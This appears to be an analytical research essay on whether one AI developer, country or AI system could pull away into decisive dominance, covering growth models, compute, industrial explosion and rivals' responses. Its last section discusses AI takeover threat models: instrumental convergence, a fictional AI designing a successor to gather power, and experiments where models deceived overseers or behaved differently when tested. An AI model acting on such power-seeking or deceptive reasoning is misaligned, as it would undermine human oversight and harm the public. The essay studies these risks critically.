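The fourth column is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a gap. In the "stable gap" case, a lasting hardware gap of 1 supports a technology gap of 1.33, because β is 1.33 times the size of λx. A technology gap of 1 supports a hardware gap of 0.5, so the full trip multiplies the original gap by two-thirds. In the "development flywheel" case the factor is 4.5, and the income gap would grow from fivefold to a hundredfold in about seven years.

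A lead can also grow for years before it fades. Suppose the leader in the "stable gap" case starts with a technology gap and a hardware gap of 0.5 each, or 65% more of both than the follower. In the first year, copying reduces the technology gap by 0.075, but learning adds 0.10, so the gap widens. The hardware gap shrinks because extra income adds 0.05 while the follower's catch-up subtracts 0.075. As its hardware advantage shrinks, the leader learns less each year. Its technology lead peaks at about 73% after almost five years and then slowly declines. Someone who saw only those five years could easily conclude that the leader had a decisive advantage.

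### Results from 4,000 simulations

Nobody has good estimates of most of these parameters, so Sytsma simulated many combinations. Each run drew every uncertain parameter at random from a range, with all values equally likely. β and ρ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. μ ranged from 0.003, meant to match today's share of world output spent on cloud infrastructure, to 0.1, meant to represent something like a wartime mobilization.

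The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital moved either quickly or slowly, which made eight combinations with 500 runs each. At the top of the range, a two-year head start gave the leader roughly a sevenfold advantage in technology, and the leader could get equally large advantages in deployment and hardware.

The table shows the share of runs in which the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. From an equal start, the leader's income per person would have to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

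| Length of head start | Fast-moving capital | Slow-moving capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In every combination, between 20% and 24% of runs converged, meaning the blocs were heading back towards equality. A longer head start hardly changed that share, because it doesn't change the strength of the feedback. But it made extreme gaps more common among the runs that diverged.

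The remaining runs, 28% on average, diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. The leader's income in these runs was only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. Almost 80% of the runs diverged, but more than a third of those ended with a modest gap of the kind many countries have today.

Technology was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware-reinvestment loop caused the gap in 80 others. According to Sytsma's summary of the work, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about 10 years with it, though a few of the runs with it took only three.

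### One assumption produces most of the hundredfold gaps

Sytsma concludes in the summary that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions", because 40% to 60% of the simulations reached a hundredfold gap. But the simulations drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws. Every run with a positive λx diverges by construction, because a positive λx makes the technology gap grow even if all the other links are zero.

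The shares therefore aren't probabilities. An equally wide range, from −0.50 to 0.30, would have made λx positive in only 37.5% of draws. Sytsma presents the results as patterns across assumptions, not forecasts, but a reader could easily mistake "40% to 60%" for the odds of economic dominance.

An estimated 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) reached that gap and more than half converged. The next table uses these two rates to show how the overall result would change if the chance of self-reinforcing technology were different and everything else stayed as RAND had it.

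| Chance that λx is positive | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (RAND) | 51% |

If we assume an intelligence explosion, the model produces extreme dominance, but that result comes mostly from the assumption. Someone who doubts that AI research will speed itself up can therefore accept the whole model and still expect extreme dominance to be unlikely.

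The upper limit of 0.50 also has a weak basis. Sytsma takes an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 logarithmic units a year and assumes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, which adds about 4.2 units a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying, which leaves about 0.5. The calculation requires that only the leader has automated research, but at least among companies, several frontier developers are automating research at the same time.

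This calculation also doesn't match the equation. In the calculation, the gap grows by a constant 0.5 each year. In the equation, λx multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. Starting from a gap of 1, five years of constant growth gives a gap of 3.5, or a 33-fold advantage in technology, while setting λx to 0.5 gives a gap of 12.2, or an advantage of almost 200,000-fold. Research that keeps accelerating could justify a positive λx, but this calculation doesn't show how large it should be.

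### Intervening early or late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do about a growing lead. For each run that reached a hundredfold gap, Sytsma reran the simulation from the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's, with some of the parameters changed.

The first package, "full-stack denial", represents strict controls on advanced chips and limits on how fast the leader can build more hardware. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The second package, "ecosystem containment", represents measures such as technical standards and procurement rules that keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both packages, the changes in the weak version are half as large as in the medium version, and those in the strong version are one and a half times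 as large.

| Package and strength | Hundredfold gaps avoided, technology self-reinforcing | Hundredfold gaps avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 67% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Containment does so badly partly because two of its three changes are to ρ and λz, which don't appear in the divergence condition for the hardware-reinvestment loop. Once the leader is short of hardware, reducing demand for its AI does little, because the leader couldn't have served all of it anyway.

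Denial changes every parameter in that condition. In the "development flywheel" case, medium denial reduces the left side from 0.09 to 0.058 and raises the right side from 0.02 to 0.034. The logarithmic gap still grows, but it takes nearly 13 years to double instead of 4.5. Under strong denial, the two sides are almost equal and doubling takes more than a century.

Neither package does much against self-reinforcing technology, but this too follows largely from the assumptions. Even the strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive draws go up to 0.50. In most runs with a positive draw, λx therefore stays positive and the gap keeps growing. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research would have a much larger effect, but the simulations don't show whether such a policy exists.

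Sytsma's main conclusion from these tests is that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The tests support this most clearly when technology is self-reinforcing. Strong denial then prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it began early, compared with 12% if it began at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial tripled the share of gaps avoided. That comparison rests on only about 80 runs, but it suggests that a follower facing the hardware-reinvestment loop could wait for better evidence if it was prepared to act strongly afterwards.

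### Gaps that grow forever

Because the equations are linear, the parameters stay the same however large the gap becomes. Real followers probably gain more from copying when they are further behind, since there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew with the gap, some of the diverging runs would converge instead, and others would settle at a very large but finite gap. With λx at 0.5, a logarithmic gap would grow about 22,000-fold over 20 years, which can't describe any real economy. The equations are most useful for working out whether a small lead will grow or shrink.

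The hardware penalty also depends only on the difference between the blocs. It applies when the leader uses its hardware more intensively than the follower, even if both have plenty of chips. If both are equally short of chips, as developers were in 2026, there is no penalty.

### If AI can't replace all labor

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so a shortage of human labor never limits production. Sytsma shows in an appendix how to relax this assumption, using the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor, and concludes that a decisive advantage remains possible. The table applies the appendix's formula to give the approximate increase in a bloc's effective labor from 10% more AI labor.

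| Elasticity of substitution | AI labor is a tenth of human labor | AI labor is ten times human labor |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.9% |

With an elasticity of 2, deploying more AI still brings a large benefit when AI does most of the work, which supports Sytsma's conclusion. With an elasticity of 0.5, the benefit nearly disappears because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. The appendix's claim that deployment becomes steadily more effective as AI takes over holds only for elasticities above one. Below one, deployment alone can widen the income gap only up to a limit. The technology gap could still widen it, since better technology in the model also makes human labor more productive.

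The elasticity will probably depend on how close AI is to doing every job. Models in 2026 can do long programming tasks but can't replace most physical work, so the RAND model describes a later stage than the current one.

### Companies catch up faster than blocs

Sytsma based the lower limit for λx on how quickly research loses its value in ordinary industries. At −0.30, a technology gap halves in a little over two years. Leads between AI developers seem to shrink faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) combined benchmark scores with weekly sales on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models easily. When a release put a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its capability lead closed at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year, halving in 12 to 17 months.

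This measures the combined effect of all the forces on the lead, so if developers also learn from having more customers, copying alone must be even faster. At −0.6, λx would be twice as strong as the strongest value in RAND's simulations. The "development flywheel" case would still diverge with that value, by 0.09 to 0.06, but many weaker cases would not.

The extra revenue from such a release lasted longer than the lead in capability. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable decline in that revenue within a year, because it carried over to the developer's later models. A developer could therefore lose its technology lead and still have extra money for compute, which is how the hardware-reinvestment loop begins. A year is too short to tell whether the revenue lasts long enough to matter.

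Other models use an assumed rate of catch-up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower to study how long an agreement to pause AI development could hold. In this model, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which by itself would halve the gap in six or seven months. Gan chose this rate so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, as in a published scenario. The rate is not based on measurements, and it is more than four times RAND's fastest rate.

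Companies also overtake one another, which can't happen in the RAND model without an outside shock. All the links between the gaps in the model are positive, so the follower can approach the leader but not pass it. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in 2026, and the leader in capability has changed many times. The model might still describe the race between the United States and China, where the leader has stayed the same. For companies, it leaves out much of what happens, including investors who back a developer before it has any income and chip owners who rent to their rivals.

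### Placing today's developers in the model

To tell whether the race between the leading developers is converging or diverging, researchers would need estimates of the model's parameters for those companies. The table lists the measurement each parameter requires and the closest available evidence.

| Parameter | What to measure | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a capability lead closes between developers with equal use and compute | −0.5 to −0.7 a year with all causes combined (Zhang and colleagues) |
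| β | How much more a model improves because its developer has more use to learn from | Small experiments only |
| ρ | How much a better model increases use | Sales on OpenRouter |
| λz | How fast a lead in use shrinks between equally good models | Little direct evidence |
| μ | How much extra compute a developer gets from extra revenue | Company accounts |
| λh | How fast a compute lead closes between developers with equal revenue | Estimates of each developer's compute |
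| τ | How much a shortage of compute slows the growth of use | Surveys about usage limits |

ρ is probably large. On OpenRouter, a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about fifteen times its share of use, other things being equal. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year, so a three-month lead would roughly double a model's share. Large companies with long contracts switch more slowly, so the effect across the whole market is probably smaller.

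β is the most important unknown, because both loops depend on it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that it is above zero. The experiment repeatedly deployed a small model on planning problems, kept the answers that passed a check, and trained the next version on them. Within five rounds, the model's performance more than doubled in every area tested. But a rival with fewer customers could generate and check answers to such problems itself, so the experiment doesn't show that having more customers gives a lasting advantage.

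Whether a lead grows or fades also depends on how long a developer keeps learning from extra use. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), a theoretical paper on products such as robots and self-driving cars, finds that keeping data private gives a large and durable advantage only if more data still improves the product substantially at the scale a single company reaches. If a developer learns most of what it can from its first hundred million users, the next hundred million add little, and β falls towards zero for all the large developers. Only the developers have the data to test this. They could compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with all of their usage data and one with half.

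μ and λh are hard to separate. On Epoch AI's median estimates, the logarithmic gap in compute between OpenAI and Anthropic shrank from 0.61 to 0.38 during 2025. OpenAI's revenue was at least twice Anthropic's all year, which should have widened the gap. If μ was 0.1, λh must have been about −0.6 or lower to produce the observed change. If μ was 0.3, λh must have been about −0.9 or lower. Both combinations fit, and researchers would need several years of data on several pairs of developers to choose between them.

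With λx at −0.6, the lead would run away only if β were above 3 in the first combination, or above about 1.2 in the second. Both values are beyond the top of RAND's range. This rough placement suggests that the race between OpenAI and Anthropic was converging in 2025, at least through the channels in the model. It relies on uncertain estimates for one pair of companies in a year when the follower had unusually popular products. AI was also not yet doing a substantial share of the research, so λx may since have moved towards zero or above it.

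## Whether the leader could pull away for good

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was shrinking in 2025, when people still did most AI research. The case for a runaway winner concerns what happens once AI does that research. Different authors have argued for different parts of the case, which comes down to five claims:

1. When AI becomes able to do nearly all AI research, one developer is a few months ahead of the others.
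2. Automated research speeds up progress so much that those months become a large lead in capability.
3. The leader uses its better AI to get most of the world's compute and the electricity to run it.
4. AI and robots build chips, power plants and more robots, and the leader outgrows everyone else.
5. No rival or government stops this in time.

If all five hold, the leader gains what Bostrom (2014) called a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that one project would probably gain it if takeoff was fast. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain it even if takeoff lasted years. Tom Davidson examined the economics in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The scenario *AI 2027* tells the whole sequence as a story in which an AI system, rather than the company that built it, ends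 up in control.

If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the final outcome has a 33% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the final outcome has a 3% chance. But these figures may be too low, because the leader might not need every step. A developer with good enough AI could perhaps take control of a government without building robots first.

### What a six-month lead is worth

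Suppose automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, and the follower automates its own research six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. The gap after that depends on how much the follower speeds up. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

| What the follower does | Gap at the start | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Time the follower then needs to cover the gap |
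|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up fourfold at the same time as the leader | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 months |
| Speeds up fourfold six months later | 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 months |
| Speeds up twofold six months later | 6 | 24 | 36 | 18 months |
| Never speeds up | 6 | 24 | 42 | 42 months |

A follower that can use the leader's AI immediately, because the leader sells it or spies steal it, ends up fewer months behind. A follower on the same path six months later stays six months behind, though each of those months now brings more progress. Only a follower that speeds up less than the leader keeps falling further behind, most likely because it is short of compute.

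Kokotajlo's original argument overlooked part of this. It started from Christiano's suggestion that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Military technology changed so quickly over the past 300 years that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to get a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

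The article equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Reaching 30 years would require a speed-up of at least 60 times.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

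The leader does worse if it depends on ideas that everyone can use. Suppose it has 300 secret ideas and the whole field publishes 100 a year, so its secrets are worth three years of public progress. If AI helps the field publish 1,000 ideas a year, the same secrets are worth less than four months. The leader has to find secret ideas ten times as fast to keep its three-year lead.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. A share that large is plausible, since by rough estimates OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more than 30% of the research compute of the three leading developers at the end of 2025. But they can't both have a decisive advantage over each other, so a 30% share can't be enough by itself.

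### Several developers may automate research together

In *AI 2027*, the American rivals of the fictional company OpenBrain release models in July 2027 that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. The real leading developers are closer together and have kept overtaking one another. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so one company could be further ahead than it looks. Still, nothing public suggests that any developer will be six months ahead of its closest rival when it automates its research.

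Still, even a short lead can matter a lot if progress is fast enough. If progress becomes four times as fast, a one-month lead equals four months of progress at the old pace, about the current gap between the leading developers. At 50 times the old pace, the speed algorithmic research reaches by September in *AI 2027*, the same lead equals more than four years of progress at the old pace.

The same scenario illustrates how a lead can grow in capability while barely growing in time. OpenBrain's AI speeds up its algorithmic research tenfold in June and 25-fold in August. DeepCent, the Chinese project, is two months behind and reaches the tenfold speedup in August. OpenBrain makes roughly two to four years of progress at the normal pace in those two months, but DeepCent is still only three months behind in November.

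A short lead also loses its value if fast progress soon runs into a limit. *AI 2027* describes a case in which ordinary research would exhaust the possible improvements in 5 to 10 years, so AI working 100 times as fast would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. A follower one month behind would reach the same limit a month later and draw level with the leader.

Forethought considers a similar "bumpy" scenario fairly plausible, in which software improves about a thousandfold and then progress slows, well before AI has automated chip factories. To pull away for good, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to get something that followers couldn't copy a few months later, such as most of the world's chips.

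### Erdil's doubts and Patel's change of mind

Researchers still disagree about how much faster automated research would be. On November 27, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil used the term to mean something like ten years of progress in six months, which is a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, a six-month lead would amount to ten years of progress.

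Erdil objects that the evidence doesn't justify high confidence. The feedback would have to continue while efficiency improved by many orders of magnitude, and it could fade much earlier, for instance if researchers run short of compute for experiments. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, sooner than the three decades Erdil and a colleague suggested in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel thought the two guests ended up agreeing on more than expected, including that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

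Patel had moved towards Kokotajlo's view two weeks before. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

One reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Another was Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Progress in mathematics made the biggest impression. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the fall of 2026 a model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours.

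The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that AI was much better at proving things than at asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while developers mostly want to know which training recipe works best. An AI that keeps trying known ideas in new combinations could therefore be very useful to a developer even if it never produced a new theory.

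The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because checking a proof by computer takes little compute, while testing a training method can take a lot. AI research may therefore speed up less than mathematics did. Patel also takes seriously how poorly current models learn on the job, and has argued for a year and a half that this limits their usefulness (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

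Patel's evidence is about speed, and is little help in judging whether one developer would pull away. OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating their research. If both speed up 20-fold in the same month, the world changes very quickly, but neither gains on the other.

### Getting most of the world's compute

Davidson suggests several ways for a company to turn a temporary software lead into a lasting one. The company could use demonstrations to attract most of the available investment. With better algorithms, it could earn more from each chip and so outbid everyone else. It could also lobby for rules that hold back its rivals, or sabotage them with cyberattacks.

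Buying most of the world's compute would take a long time, because factories can't suddenly make many more chips. If a developer started with 15% of the world's compute and bought half of all new chips, it would have 37% of the total after one year and 45% after two, assuming the total grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently. Its rivals would have their own contracts, and cloud companies have good reasons to keep more than one customer. Each new chip also needs electricity, and new power plants take years to build.

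A government could move chips much faster. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10%. American officials draw up a plan to take over other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry in emergencies. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50% without any new chips.

Better software could also make up for a small share of the chips. A developer with 15% of the world's chips would have 64% of the world's effective compute if its software got ten times as much out of each chip as everyone else's did. This advantage would disappear as soon as rivals learned the same methods, so the leader would have to use it before then to get more chips, which rivals can't copy. The software lead would have to last for years if the leader bought the chips on the market, but perhaps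 only weeks if a government seized them.

### When AI and robots build more of themselves

Once AI can also do physical work, factories could make the machines for more factories without waiting for workers. People who study this call it an industrial explosion. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots by themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

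Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes the most careful estimate so far of how fast the economy could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything it made. It uses American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. The estimate assumes that AI and robots do all the work, but that technology doesn't otherwise improve.

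Each row of the table adds a constraint to those above it. The first column of results assumes that factories run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and the second assumes that they never stop.

| Constraint added | Doubling time, with maintenance stops | Doubling time, without stops |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
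| Mining and fuel get more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Replacing workers adds little to the doubling time because robots would pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make and does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it would repay its cost in about six weeks. Current robots aren't nearly dexterous enough for this, but Binder assumes advanced AI would solve the problem. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing labor took ten times as much compute, the economy would double in a little over two years at the rate factories operate today.

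Energy is a bigger obstacle. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder calculates that an economy powered entirely by solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months, and one powered by nuclear plants in about 17, not counting construction delays. The 12-month figure in the table assumes that mining costs double, so the estimates in the lower rows are probably too optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, an earlier article on the subject, also argues that energy limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself.

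Construction time matters more as growth gets faster. If the economy could otherwise double every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up resources that could have more than quadrupled in that time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder estimates that if resources wait an average of two years in unfinished buildings, the doubling time would be about 17 months, even if all other equipment arrived instantly.

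Today's economy also produces too little machinery and construction for this kind of growth. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Binder finds that this change would take several years. A converted economy might therefore double in a year, but growth in the first year after automation would be much slower.

Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that their forecasts amount to a prediction that full automation won't happen. That seems right to me for the physical economy, since the tables give no obvious reason why an economy without workers would grow at only 3%. But laws and local opposition could still slow growth, and they already delay data centers. According to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder believes competition would wear down such restraints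 because countries that grew slowly would fall behind. In Binder's example, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year if they saved everything. If one saved only half, its output would be less than half the other's after about two years.

Technological progress could make growth much faster than these estimates. Davidson considers doubling times of weeks eventually possible, but nobody can check that against government statistics. I consider a doubling time of one to two years reasonably well supported if full automation happens, and a doubling time of weeks speculative.

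### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that this would change after full automation, because a larger economy could invest in more AI and robots and would therefore grow faster. The simplest formula for this is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy that is 50% larger grows 50% faster. In the table, the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. I chose k so that the leader's growth starts at 5% a year.

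| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 10% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 20% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 50% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% | 100% |

The leader gains slowly for 15 years and then pulls far ahead of everyone else. The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being accurate before then. Whether the leader gets from 75% to 92% depends on how fast real economies can grow before they reach physical limits. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years.

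One objection is that if the countries outside the United States, which produce about three-quarters of world output, traded with one another, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. To pull away, a country would therefore first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks leadership in AI could provide this. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. (A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight changes it from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

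No country makes everything it needs, and leaving the world's chip supply chain would be especially damaging. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country whose economy doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, so it might accept the loss, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that technology spreads. The leader has to invent things that others can copy. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German factories build robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. The American government could forbid this, but American companies would lose revenue and Chinese ones might take their place.

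A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because spies couldn't join an all-AI team and no employee would know the secrets. This is a good point about research methods that stay inside a data center. It doesn't apply to robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart, or to AI services, since customers can train their own models on the answers.

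Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A group of allies might do this to stay ahead of authoritarian countries. Its members would have to trust one another, because once 51% of the world had outgrown the other 49%, a majority of the winners could then outgrow the rest.

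A single company would find it much harder. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Davidson supposes that a company with the only frontier AI gets $1 trillion of it, which then doubles every month. After nine months the company has $512 trillion. The next table uses Binder's doubling times instead and assumes, in the company's favor, that the rest of the world doesn't grow at all.

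| Doubling time | Time to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months |
| 9 months | 6.5 years |
| 14 months | 10 years |
| 26 months | 19 years |

If industry doubled every 14 months, a six-month head start would make the leader's industry only about 35% larger than an otherwise equal follower's. If it doubled every month, the leader's would be 64 times as large. So a short lead in software becomes industrial dominance only if the leader's AI quickly invents much better ways of making things. Davidson has since become more optimistic about this, because AI at the end of a software explosion would be much more capable than the AI that started it.

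The industrial stage probably favors countries with many factories, so China could lose the race to automate research and still win the race to build robots, especially if its government overruled local opposition.

An economy that gets far ahead could still lose its lead when technology reaches its limits, because the leader would stop improving and the others would catch up. Davidson thinks that resources in space could make the lead permanent, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the solar system and keep it. If countries could claim resources only in proportion to their output, expanding into space would preserve a lead without enlarging it.

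### What rivals and governments could do

Davidson deliberately leaves out military action, and the LessWrong commenter's case for a small country assumes that nobody attacks it or cuts off its trade. These are large omissions, because nobody can hide a data center that needs a gigawatt of power or the factories that make its chips.

The cheapest way for a rival to respond would be to steal the leader's model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies take a model's weights in under two hours, although China still lacks the compute to make full use of them. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, argued that developers should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligent model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American developers could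 no longer slow down safely. If theft is that easy, the leader can't keep its advantage in software for long.

A rival might also use force. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers what China would do if it knew that the United States would have superintelligence three months earlier. China might strike American data centers, or the two countries might reach a deal. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese data centers, and Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, where a single company makes more than 80% of American AI chips. An attack there would hurt American developers most, so the leader's dependence on one island makes its lead less secure.

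Governments also have power over developers in their own country. They can require licenses, break up a monopoly, take over a company or cut off its electricity. Kokotajlo responds that a company wouldn't need to fight its government, because it could gain control through lobbying and political campaigns. This happens in *AI 2027*, where by the end of 2027 senior officials rely on OpenBrain's AI for advice and turn down China's offer of a treaty because they believe they are winning.

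The other difficulty is that faster progress leaves less time to respond. If progress is four times as fast, a law that takes a year to pass arrives after what would have been four years of progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the events of the 20th century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. The paper recommends preparing in advance, for example by spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across several democracies so that no single country controls them all.

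An early agreement would avoid some of these problems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. The states' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how certain they are that superintelligence is possible.

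In the model, if both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. If one is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other tries to overtake it. Pausing is hardest when the two are almost level and the winner takes everything. The model has only two players and treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out companies that might resist a pause. It also doesn't show how either state could check that the other had stopped. Kokotajlo's group has since proposed *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China would open their AI research to each other, as Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare.

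States are much better placed to stop the industrial stage than the software stage. A leader that has to build power plants and robot factories gives everyone several years to notice and respond. A software explosion could be over in months, with no change visible from outside the buildings where it happened.

### An AI system that seeks power for itself

The leader that pulls away could also be the AI itself, not only a company or a country. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. A system whose goal is to prove theorems, for example, could prove more of them with more chips and none if someone switched it off. Bostrom developed this into the idea that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones, which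 is called instrumental convergence. Acquiring compute and energy is an obvious example, because both help with nearly any final goal.

The argument is strongest for goals without an upper limit. An assistant that only has to book a flight doesn't need a data center. Bostrom answers that even a system with a limited goal could use extra resources to become more certain that it had succeeded. But a system that is already 99.9% sure gains very little from more certainty, and taking resources is risky because people may notice and shut the system down. The system might also have other goals, such as following instructions or the law, that outweigh its reason to take more.

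In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the general claim. Gallow asked which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favor. Such an agent is more likely than chance to keep its desires unchanged, leave less to luck and keep its options open. Gallow found no similar general tendency to acquire resources, and concluded that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. However, developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so the result doesn't settle which choices a trained system would favor.

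*AI 2027* bases its argument more on training than on logic. Its fictional system, Agent-4, learns by completing long, difficult tasks. Getting information and resources helps with most of them, so training keeps rewarding this behavior until the system pursues them for their own sake. It then designs a successor to gather power and resources on its behalf. Training could produce this result, but it can also reward restraint. In experiments, some models have deceived the people overseeing them or behaved differently when they thought they were being tested. These experiments show that models can act this way in situations researchers set up, but they are weaker evidence about what models do in ordinary use.

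Kokotajlo expects that misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil does not. They discussed how much it matters that current models mostly seem well-meaning. When people can easily correct a system, its good behavior is some evidence of good goals, but a system with bad goals would also have reason to behave well.

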